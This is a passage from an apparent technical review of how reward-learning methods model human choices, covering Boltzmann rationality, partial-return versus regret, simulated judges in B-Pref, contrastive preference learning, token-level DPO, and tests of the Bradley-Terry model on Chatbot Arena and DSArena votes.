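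Their first theorem shows that when actions can vary continuously, a person's behaviour can be arbitrarily close to the assumed model while the learner's estimate of the reward is off by a large part of the possible range. In their example, someone chooses a number between 0 and 1, and an unknown parameter θ determines whether low or high numbers earn more. Her θ is close to 0, so low numbers are better. But she greatly overvalues a tiny interval around 1, and the only choice the learner sees is 1, so it concludes that θ is close to 1. Her behaviour still differs very little from the model overall because the interval is so small.

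The construction places her one peculiarity exactly where the data happen to be, which Hong and colleagues consider unlikely in practice. Their second theorem rules such cases out by requiring the logarithm of each action's probability to be a strongly concave function of the reward parameters, both for the person and for the model. Roughly, this means that an action cannot lose favour and then regain it as a parameter increases. Someone who already prefers chocolate to vanilla should not switch to vanilla when chocolate gets better. Under this condition,

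average squared error in the reward parameters ≤ (2/c) × D,

where D is the divergence averaged over the states the person visits, and c measures how strongly the function curves. Every improvement in the model then lowers the limit on the error. The theorem also assumes that the person's behaviour would determine the true parameters if the learner had the right model.

The condition can fail in simple tasks. In one example, a three-by-three grid, going up from the centre is best when a parameter is below 4 or above 6, but not in between.

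The same reasoning suggests that comparisons are more fragile when the gap between two partial returns is large. If that gap is the only unknown, the curvature of the log-probability is P(1 − P), which is 0.25 at even odds but only 0.007 at a gap of 5. The bound is therefore nearly 40 times looser for an easy pair than for a close one. Neural networks generally don't meet the condition at all, because their loss is not a bowl-shaped function of their weights.

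Hong and colleagues gave simulated people specific biases, such as underestimating how often a move goes wrong or caring too little about the future. When the learner's model of their behaviour had only a small error, so did the reward it inferred. They then collected demonstrations from 10 people playing Lunar Lander, a game in which the player lands a craft on a pad. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. As the researchers made the learner's model more like the players' behaviour, the learner's estimate of the pad's position improved steadily. These tests support the optimistic theorem, but each required the learner to infer only one number, such as the reward at the goal or the position of the pad, while a reward network has thousands of weights and can go wrong in many more ways.

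Larger errors in the model can do harm even without a contrived example. *Human irrationality* (2021) reports that assuming Boltzmann rationality greatly harmed reward inference when the simulated person had a different bias, both in random tasks and in a driving task. The learner often did much better if it assumed the right type of bias, such as short-sightedness, even with the wrong strength. It is therefore more urgent for a designer to find out whether people consider what happens after a segment than to measure exactly how much weight they give it.

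### Judges that make mistakes on purpose

Comparisons have their own test of robustness. Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *B-Pref*, built a benchmark of two walking tasks and two robot-arm tasks with simulated judges that err in different ways. A judge's score for a segment of H steps is

score = Σ_t γ^(H−t) r_t,

where r_t is the task's own reward. The discounting runs backwards, so that a γ below 1 gives the most weight to the end of the clip. Each judge departs from the perfect one in a single respect.

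| Judge | How it answers |
|---|---|
| Perfect | Always picks the segment with the higher sum |
| Random | Follows the partial-return model with β = 1 |
| Mistaken | Gives the wrong answer 10 per cent of the time |
| Short-sighted | Uses γ = 0.9, so a step ten before the last counts about 35 per cent as much |
| Skipping | Declines to answer if both sums are low |
| Indifferent | Calls a tie if the sums are close |

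Lee and colleagues trained agents with an updated version of the method of Christiano and colleagues and with PEBBLE, a newer method in which the agent first explores a wide range of behaviour to make the early comparisons more informative. Over ten runs, they measured each agent's return as a share of what ordinary reinforcement learning achieved with the true reward, or its success rate on the robot-arm tasks.

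Both methods did fairly well with the perfect, skipping and indifferent judges, and often badly with the random and mistaken ones. PEBBLE did better than the older method in most tasks. On the harder walking task, with a four-legged robot, the skipping and indifferent judges were more useful than the perfect one. A possible reason is that a perfect judge has to pick a winner even when two segments are almost equally good, which pushes their learned rewards too far apart.

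The damage from wrong answers is unsurprising, because the learner used the basic formula without the allowance for random answers that Christiano and colleagues added. How often the random judge errs also depends on how far apart the summed rewards in a task usually are.

None of these judges tests the main assumption, that people choose by summed reward, because all six start from the sum of the task's rewards. Even the short-sighted one only changes the weights. None of them prefers a segment because it ends in a promising position or because the agent acted well from a bad one. A method that assumes summed reward can therefore do well on the benchmark just by handling noise. Designing a method for judges who care about regret doesn't improve its score, and may even lower it.

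Later work has the same problem. *RIME* (2024), a method for learning from unreliable answers, takes its perfect, indifferent and mistaken judges from B-Pref. Its indifferent judge calls a tie when the summed rewards differ by less than a tenth of what the current policy earns on average over a stretch of the same length. This threshold is more realistic, but it still depends on sums. Simulated judges are more informative when they follow a different model from the one the learner assumes, as in the experiments with regret-based judges and a partial-return learner.

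### Methods that do not assume summed reward

Designers can reduce their reliance on the partial-return assumption by changing what people compare. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) uses whole trajectories instead of segments for this reason. When a trajectory runs to the end of the task, no reward comes after the clip, which removes one source of disagreement between regret and partial return. However, people have to watch much longer clips. To limit the number of comparisons, the method starts from a hand-written reward function and learns only a correction to it. It needed far fewer comparisons than methods that learned the whole reward function, but the judge was again a program that followed the Bradley-Terry model with the trajectories' returns as scores.

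A more direct approach is to assume regret and train the policy without a reward function. Hejna, Rafailov and colleagues (2023) do this in *Contrastive Preference Learning*. They assume that the ideal agent maximises reward plus a bonus for randomness, whose size is α. The optimal policy π then satisfies

A*(s, a) = α ln π(a | s),

so that the more probable an action is, the higher its advantage. This is the relationship between value and probability in Boltzmann-rational choice, with α in place of 1/β. The researchers put it into the regret model, which gives

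P(A) = exp(α Σ_A γ^t ln π(a_t | s_t)) / [exp(α Σ_A γ^t ln π(a_t | s_t)) + exp(α Σ_B γ^t ln π(a_t | s_t))].

The formula now uses only the probabilities that the policy gives to the actions in the two segments, without rewards or state values. With α and γ both set to 1, the predicted probability of choosing segment A is the product of its action probabilities divided by the sum of the products for both segments. If the policy gives the two actions in segment A probabilities of 0.8 and 0.5, their product is 0.4. If it gives those in segment B probabilities of 0.2 and 0.5, their product is 0.1. The predicted probability of choosing A is then 0.4 / (0.4 + 0.1), or 0.8. Training adjusts the policy until such predictions match the judge's choices, and the trained policy can be used without any reinforcement learning.

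The formula still predicts 0.8 if the products fall from 0.4 and 0.1 to 0.04 and 0.01, so the policy can match the choices while shifting most of its probability to actions that nobody has judged. To discourage this, Hejna and colleagues multiply the sum for the rejected segment by a number below 1. With a factor of 0.5, the prediction is 0.56 for the original products and 0.29 for the smaller ones, so training now favors keeping the chosen actions probable.

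"Contrastive Preference Learning" compared its method with a standard one, which fits rewards under the partial-return model and then trains an agent on a fixed set of recordings. Contrastive learning did as well or better on most of the simulated robot-arm tasks, and it took less computing because it trained only one network. But the simulated judge chose by regret, calculated using an expert agent, so the comparison favoured the new method, just as B-Pref favours methods that assume partial return.

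*SP3O*, by Assmus, Zhang and Ying, asks less of a human judge than regret does, since she has only to guess how the agent she is watching will continue. Its score for a segment of L steps is

score = r_1 + γr_2 + … + γ^(L−2) r_(L−1) + γ^(L−1) Q̂(s_L, a_L),

where Q̂ is her estimate of the return that this agent will collect from the last step onwards, including the reward for that step. The estimate may be wrong by a limited amount. Suppose, without discounting, that segment A has rewards of 1 before its last step and she expects 5 more, while B has rewards of 3 and she expects 2 more. The scores are 6 and 5, so she picks A with probability 0.73. If she ignored the future, she would pick it with probability 0.12.

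Unlike regret, this score doesn't subtract the value of the starting state, so a segment can win because it began in a good state. This adds noise, but the researchers prove that it doesn't bias the training on average, because the starting states don't depend on the change in policy that the comparison is meant to evaluate.

The method uses the size of each preference as well as its direction, so it collects several answers about each pair and converts the share of votes into log-odds. If 40 of 50 answers favour A, the estimated difference in score is ln(0.8/0.2), or 1.39. The method then raises the policy's probability of taking the actions in A in proportion to this difference, within limits that keep each update small.

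Longer segments make the judge's guess about the future matter less, but leave fewer segments to learn from when total viewing time is fixed. With γ = 0.99, lengthening segments from 5 to 50 steps reduces the weight of an error in her guess from 96 to 61 per cent, while the other part of the researchers' error bound grows by a factor of about 3.2. In one of the simulated robot tasks, the best segment length increased with the viewing time available, as expected from this trade-off.

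The researchers compared SP3O with three other methods that work without a reward model, using three simulated robots and 100 runs per setting. In the longest episodes, SP3O beat all three methods on every robot with at least one of the three segment lengths tried. They did not compare it with the standard method of fitting a reward function, so the results do not show whether dropping the partial-return assumption helped. The simulated judge also had an advantage over any person because it used the rewards the agent actually collected after the segment, which a person would have to guess.

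In a further test, the researchers trained a language model to produce less toxic text by comparing single sentences instead of whole passages. SP3O did better than one rival and about as well as another, and it gained more from longer passages than either. An automatic toxicity score decided each comparison based on the sentences alone, not on what might follow, so this test did not use the judge that the theory describes.

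The robot experiments also used far more answers than people could give. With episodes of 1,000 steps and segments of 20, the reported settings amount to 2,250 pairs per update and 50 answers per pair, or more than 11 million answers over 100 updates. Christiano and colleagues used 5,500 human comparisons for an Atari game. The researchers accept that their method suits only tasks where feedback is easy to obtain, and suggest getting it from AI judges or a model of people's preferences.

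## Evidence from comparisons of language model answers

Developers also train language models on human comparisons, but they usually show people two whole answers to the same prompt instead of two short clips. The state is the conversation so far and the action is the complete answer, so each segment has one step and its partial return has one term. The partial-return model is then the Bradley-Terry model with one score from the reward network for each answer. A reader may weigh every paragraph, go by the last line or react to one glaring mistake, and the network can fit a single score in each case. These comparisons can therefore test whether one score per answer is enough and whether the logistic curve has the right shape, but not whether people add up rewards. If the conversation ends with the answer, they also can't distinguish partial return from regret, since both answers follow the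 same prompt and nothing comes after them.

### What comes after an answer

Many conversations last several turns, but *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* points out that the developers of chatbots such as ChatGPT and Sparrow learned scores for single answers, then trained the model to maximise each answer's score on its own. This amounts to setting the discount factor γ to zero, so that nothing after the current answer counts. The paper calls this "an unexplained decision", because a reward function for a task with several steps is meant to be summed over all of them. The comparisons can't be used to find a better value, since choices between one-step segments contain no information about γ.

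Suppose a user asks a vague question, and the chatbot can either guess what she means or ask her to clarify.

| Reply | Reward now | Reward from later turns | Optimal advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guess | 2 | 1 | −2 |
| Ask | 0 | 5 | 0 |

If people compare replies by immediate reward, the network learns the first column. A chatbot trained with γ = 0 will then guess, although asking is worth 2 points more over the whole conversation. If people compare replies by regret, the network learns the last column, and the reply with the highest score is the best one whatever γ is. The developers could run the same code in both cases, so they don't need to justify γ = 0 if they interpret the score as an advantage.

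This makes the practice consistent, but the paper has no data on whether people judge chatbot replies by regret. To judge by regret, a rater would have to foresee how the user will respond. The new interpretation also doesn't give developers a reward function they could add up over a conversation. Learning one with the regret model remains a research problem for tasks this complex.

*A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) applies the same idea to unfinished answers, arguing that readers judge such an answer by how they expect it to turn out.

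### Rewards for single tokens

A language model produces an answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q*, treat each token as a step. The state is the prompt plus all the tokens so far, and the action is the next token. An answer is then a trajectory, and its score is a sum of rewards, as it was for a robot segment. The two answers being compared may differ in length.

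They use this to reinterpret *direct preference optimisation* (DPO), which trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward network. DPO puts the following score for each answer into the Bradley-Terry formula:

score = α Σ_t ln(π(a_t | s_t) / π_ref(a_t | s_t)).

Here π is the model in training, π_ref is the model it started from, and α is the weight of a penalty for moving away from π_ref. Suppose α is 1 and answer A has two tokens. Training has made the first token twice as probable and the second 1.5 times as probable, so A's score is ln 2 + ln 1.5, or 1.10. If training has left the probabilities of answer B's tokens unchanged, B's score is 0 and the predicted probability of choosing A is 0.75.

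For an optimal π, each term in the sum is the optimal advantage of a token. The intermediate state values cancel within each sum, as they do in regret, and the value of the prompt cancels when the two answers are compared, because both share it. The advantages therefore predict the same choices as the token rewards. Rafailov and colleagues conclude that DPO can find the best policy for any token rewards, as long as both answers start from the same prompt and run to the end.

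This formula contains a sum because the probability of an answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, and the logarithm of a product is a sum. The sum does not depend on how people read, so DPO would use the same formula for a reader who looked only at the last sentence.

Splitting a person's reward for an answer into token rewards is a separate step, which *Selective Preference Optimization via Token-Level Reward Function Estimation* (2024) states as an explicit assumption. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (2025) first derives the token-level form of DPO with the whole reward arriving at the last token, and only then introduces the split. The assumption rules out very little because the state contains every earlier token, so a reward function can assign the whole answer's score to the last token.

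Rafailov and colleagues examined whether a model learns which tokens matter from training on whole answers. They trained a small model on summaries of Reddit posts and looked at its token scores for a post about a job offer. They then changed the salary in a correct summary from $38,000 to $250,000 and the entry-level job to a management one. The scores changed mainly at the two errors. They call this a qualitative observation and ask for larger studies.

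They also had the model search for summaries with a high total score. Keeping the five best partial summaries at each step raised its win rate by 10 to 15 per cent, with GPT-4 as the judge. Keeping more produced much longer summaries that won less often, so a higher total did not always mean a better summary.

### Whole runs of an agent

The question of summing arises again when a language model works as an agent, calling tools and writing files over many turns. Rafailov and colleagues suggested that DPO on complete runs could teach an agent how to explore. *Agentic Multi-Turn Reasoning* (2026) breaks a preference between two runs into several comparisons between matching stages, so that the agent can learn which intermediate decisions helped. The preferences come from a scoring rule that favours correct solutions first, then fewer tool calls and fewer steps. *Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards*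 (2026) instead gives each whole run of a coding agent a single Bradley-Terry score, fitted to comparisons with other runs at the same task.

Neither method shows how people judge a long run. The best recent evidence comes from *DSArena* (Sun, Huang and colleagues, 2026), which let people submit their own data and compare two complete analyses by anonymous agents. It collected 2,038 votes from 779 users on 12 language models. A run took 25 turns and 12 minutes on average and usually ended in a report. The researchers fitted one Bradley-Terry score per language model, then added nine measured features of the runs to the formula. The table shows five of these features. Its last column shows how much the odds of winning multiply when a run's lead on that feature, measured on a logarithmic scale, grows by one standard deviation, with the models and the other eight features held fixed.

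| Feature | Votes won by the run with more of it | Change in odds, other features fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Running time | 69.3% | × 1.59 |
| Turns | 62.4% | × 0.99 |
| Words in the report | 68.3% | × 0.81 |
| Figures | 57.2% | × 1.68 |
| Tables | 68.7% | × 1.58 |

Runs with more turns won more often, but this advantage disappeared once the researchers controlled for the other features. Users seem to have rewarded what the turns produced rather than the turns themselves. This is only weak evidence against a sum over steps, because a turn that achieves nothing could have zero reward, and the estimate for turns is imprecise (95 per cent interval 0.67 to 1.48). The most common reason users gave, in 61 per cent of votes with a stated reason, was that the winning analysis was more complete. This is closer to adding up merits than to judging by a peak or an ending, but a user can think an analysis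 complete without scoring its parts.

Three language models also judged 500 of the pairs. In 37 pairs, all three rated one report as having better figures and the other as more correct. Users chose the more correct report in 40.5 per cent of these cases, and the three models chose it in 68 to 78 per cent. The models' own ratings determined which report counted as more correct, so the comparison favours the models. Even so, the users may have cared more about figures or may have missed the errors.

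### Close calls and hidden differences

A near-even vote between two answers may mean that they are about equally good, or that one is much better but the difference is hard to notice, for example because a fluent answer contains a subtle error. The Bradley-Terry model treats both cases as a small gap in reward. Xing (2026) builds a theory around this ambiguity in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*.

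Xing writes the log-odds of choosing A over B as

log-odds = η + β(R_A − R_B).

R is the reward a person would assign after full deliberation, and η is a default, such as a tendency to pick the first answer. The multiplier β measures attention and can differ from pair to pair. The form is loosely based on the theory of costly attention. With no default, a reward gap of 0.1 at β = 1 and a gap of 2 at β = 0.05 both give log-odds of 0.1, so people choose the better answer 52.5 per cent of the time.

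More votes make the 52.5 per cent estimate more precise but don't show which case applies. Xing proves that if the defaults can be chosen freely, any rewards are consistent with any set of votes. Inattention also makes votes less informative. At log-odds of 0.1, a learner needs at least 325 votes to identify the better answer with at most a 5 per cent risk of error, even if β is known. If attention halves, this minimum roughly quadruples.

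### A test for a single score

If every pair has the same β and there are no defaults, attention only changes the scale of the scores. If β varies, there may be no scores that fit. Xing gives an exact test. Go round any cycle of items and add up the log-odds of each item against the next. If Bradley-Terry scores r exist, the sum for three items is

(r_A − r_B) + (r_B − r_C) + (r_C − r_A) = 0.

Conversely, if the sum is zero around every cycle, we can give one item a score of 0 and find every other item's score by adding the log-odds along any path from the first item to it. All paths give the same total, so the scores fit every pair.

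Votes can fail the test even if every majority is right. In Xing's example, the true rewards of A, B and C are 2, 1 and 0, but people notice the difference between B and C much more easily than the difference between A and B or between A and C. The table uses one of the scales Xing considers, with no defaults.

| Pair | Reward gap | Attention β | Log-odds | Vote for the better item |
|---|---|---|---|---|
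| A against B | 1 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 59.9% |
| A against C | 2 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 59.9% |
| B against C | 1 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 88.1% |

The sum around the cycle is 0.4 + 2.0 − 0.4 = 2.0, so no scores fit. Fitting the Bradley-Terry model anyway, with equal numbers of votes on each pair, gives scores of about 0.98 for A, 1.11 for B and 0 for C. This ranks B above A, although 60 per cent of people prefer A to B, because the fit ranks items by their overall share of wins when all pairs are equally common. A wins 59.9 per cent of its comparisons, while B wins 64.1 per cent because it beats C so often. The fitted scores therefore depend on which pairs the designer shows, as well as on what people value.

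Comparisons can pass the test even if the scores don't measure quality. For example, a fixed liking for concise answers adds a constant to the score of each concise answer, so every cycle still sums to zero. The test checks the assumptions of single scores and a logistic curve together, so a failure may be due to the curve rather than to varying attention. In the earlier example of Thurstone's model, each item has a single score, but the probabilities of 75, 75 and 91.1 per cent give log-odds that sum to −0.13 around the cycle.

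### Votes on Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena is a public website where people put a question to two anonymous language models and vote for the better answer. Xing applied the test to these votes, treating each language model as an item. The data contained 57,477 votes on 64 models. Xing removed ties, which made up 31 per cent of the votes, and then pairs with fewer than 100 remaining votes. This left 15,001 votes on 74 pairs drawn from 32 models.

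Some cycles will have a non-zero sum by chance, so Xing measured how much of the variation in log-odds no set of scores could explain, and compared this with the same share in simulated votes that followed the Bradley-Terry model exactly. The unexplained share was 4.2 per cent in the real votes and averaged 2.5 per cent in the simulations. Only about 0.8 per cent of the simulations had a share as large as the real one. The Bradley-Terry model is therefore wrong for these votes, but not by much. Xing estimates that the best scores lose about 0.0013 bits of information per vote after allowing for sampling noise (a fair coin toss carries one bit).

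The result depends somewhat on how the analyst handles ties. When Xing counted them as half a win for each side, the p-value rose from 0.008 to 0.06, and the effect was no longer significant when pairs with few votes were included. Coding questions had the largest unexplained share of any topic, at 8.1 per cent against 4.5 per cent expected from noise, but this difference was not significant. Xing sees the order of the topics as consistent with the attention theory, because code is hard to evaluate. But mathematical answers can also be hard to check, and mathematics showed no excess.

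Xing does not attribute the misfit to attention, because combining votes from many people and many questions can produce non-zero sums by itself, and because the website chose which models to pair. The analysis also does not count actual voting cycles, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. It shows that these cycles and all other departures from the model together account for a small part of the pattern in the combined votes.

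### When only the ranking matters

A model of choice may be slightly wrong and still produce useful scores. In *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, Sun, Shen and Ton (2024) ask whether developers need the Bradley-Terry model. On Chatbot Arena, each language model takes part in thousands of comparisons, the situation Bradley-Terry was designed for. In reward learning, each answer usually appears in only one comparison, so the network has to predict scores from features of the text. They prove that under suitable conditions a network trained on enough comparisons recovers the differences in reward. But a developer who only wants to pick the best of several answers needs just their order, so scores of 1, 2 and 3 work as well as scores of 1, 10 and 11.

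Their alternative is an ordinary classifier that treats the two answers in a comparison as separate examples, one labelled a winner and the other a loser. It learns to predict the label from the answer and its prompt, and the predicted log-odds of winning serve as the score. Because the classifier doesn't have to process answers in pairs, a developer can use standard software.

The researchers compared the methods in more than 12,000 runs, which covered:

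- six language models, namely three open models, each with and without extra training on example answers
- two sets of prompts, one about helpfulness and one about harmlessness
- three ways of choosing which answers to pair
- six levels of labelling error and four amounts of data, from 5,000 to 40,000 comparisons
- three scoring methods: a Bradley-Terry network, a classifier network and a classifier built from decision trees
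- five repetitions with different random seeds.

An existing reward model supplied the true scores, and a program, not a person, chose the better answer with a probability that followed the logistic curve. To test a learned score, the researchers used it to pick the best of 500 answers and measured the improvement in true score.

The classifiers generally did better than the Bradley-Terry network. The network did better when fewer than 10 per cent of the labels were wrong, but its results worsened faster as errors increased. With a moderate error rate, the classifiers did better at every amount of data. Since the program's choices followed the Bradley-Terry model, these results show that a learner based on the correct model of choice can still pick worse answers than one that does not use it. They are not evidence that the model misdescribes people.

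Comparing answers to different prompts also helped, especially when answers to the same prompt were similar in quality. Answers to different prompts tend to differ more in score, so the simulated judge made fewer mistakes. Such comparisons, for example between a recipe and a poem, may be harder for people than for the simulated judge.

The order of the scores is enough only if the system picks one answer and stops. When an agent adds up scores over several turns, their sizes also matter, and so does the model that the learner used to infer them. Suppose one plan earns scores of 3 and 0 over two turns and another earns 2 and 2. The second has the higher total, 4 against 3. Squaring every score keeps the single turns in the same order, but the first plan then has the higher total, 9 against 8.

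### A different β for each comparison

Some errors are predictable. In a well-known experiment by Tversky and Kahneman, people read about Linda, who studied philosophy and cared about social justice. Most of them considered it more likely that she was a bank teller and a feminist than that she was a bank teller, which is impossible. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, from May 2026, proposes giving such answers less weight by setting β separately for each comparison:

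β = 1 / (1 + exp(−k(θ − D))).

D is a language model's estimate of the probability that the person's choice reflects a bias. The researchers tune two constants, the threshold θ and the steepness k. With θ = 0.5 and k = 10, for example, β is 0.95 when D is 0.2 and 0.05 when D is 0.8. If the two answers currently have equal scores, a comparison with D = 0.2 moves them about 20 times as strongly as one with D = 0.8. D depends on the choice as well as the question, so β stays high for someone who gets the Linda problem right.

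A β that varies with outside information affects which comparisons the network has to fit, whereas rescaling the rewards can offset a single β.

The researchers tested the method on questions that psychologists and others had designed to trigger biases. They built the training data themselves rather than collecting choices from people, and made the biased answer usually beat the correct one. They then trained a reward network and a language model on this data. In the larger test, the language model answered 42.4 per cent of 2,900 new questions correctly before this training.

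| Biased and correct labels in the training data | Correct answers with β = 1 | Correct answers with varying β |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1 | 47.9% | 82.7% |
| 3 to 1 | 1.8% | 67.6% |
| 5 to 1 | 1.8% | 53.5% |

Other fixed values of β and random values did as badly as 1 on the 3-to-1 data. A second test gave similar results, with 49 per cent correct against 9 to 10 per cent, but it had only 21 questions. Training on the larger dataset with varying β did not significantly change the model's results on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions.

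The improvement depended on how well the language model that estimated D recognised each bias. After the researchers used 20 labelled examples of each bias to correct its systematic errors, the model identified the more biased of two answers in the larger dataset 82 per cent of the time. Accuracy rose by over 80 percentage points for the 21 kinds of bias that the model recognised more than 85 per cent of the time, but by at most one point for the four that it recognised less than 55 per cent of the time.

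Much of the correct information thus came from the language model rather than the simulated people. The formula also misdescribes a biased person. With β near zero she would choose almost at random, but in the 3-to-1 data she picks the wrong answer three times out of four. A positive β can't reproduce that, whereas a default like Xing's η can. The method works by ignoring suspect choices. The researchers acknowledge that letting a language model overrule people's stated preferences risks paternalism, but defend doing so for biases that psychologists have long studied.

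### Inconsistent people and people who disagree

The Bradley-Terry model can fit a set of votes well even if no individual chooses at random. A 73 per cent vote for answer A could come from one person who picks it 73 times in 100, or from 100 people, 73 of whom always pick it. Sun, Shen and Ton derive the model from the second situation. In their account, each person has a fixed bias towards or against every answer, and all the randomness comes from who is asked. If the differences between these biases follow a logistic distribution, the votes fit the model exactly. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) derives the model another way, by giving each answer a range of possible scores and making specific assumptions about their distribution.

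Pooling different people's comparisons can also make the model fail, even when it fits each person. Suppose three people rank three answers as A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B. Each person is consistent, but two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. The log-odds around this cycle add up to 3 ln 2, or about 2.08, whereas the Bradley-Terry model requires them to add up to zero.

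Pooled choices can depart from the Bradley-Terry model even when people agree about which answer is better. Xing analysed an experiment in which 25 people made 31,854 choices between two tilted bars, picking the one closer to a target angle. The most reliable person's log-odds of picking the closer bar rose by 2.70 for each step of difference between the bars, and the least reliable person's by 0.45. If these two people chose between answers with the same reliability, and both scored answers A, B and C at 2, 1 and 0, an equal mix of their choices would favour A over B 77.4 per cent of the time, and B over C equally often. From those figures, the Bradley-Terry model predicts 92.1 per cent for A over C, but the pooled figure would be 85.3 per cent.

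The two sources of misfit need different remedies. If a person is inconsistent, more time, better information or repeated questions can help. Xing also suggests recording how long people take to choose. In the experiment with the bars, participants took 2.2 seconds on average when the bars were equally good and 1.4 seconds when the difference was largest, so response time reflected the size of the gap in a way that a single choice did not. If people want different things, more careful answers will only make the disagreement clearer. A system that lowers β for unusual choices may then discard a minority's values as mistakes.

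In DSArena, Sun, Huang and colleagues fitted separate scores for the different reasons users gave for their votes. GPT-5.6 Sol came first for accuracy and Claude Opus 5 for completeness. Users may have different priorities, or the same users may look for different things in different tasks. These explanations are hard to tell apart in ordinary data, and DSArena has too few votes per user to do so, with an average of less than three.
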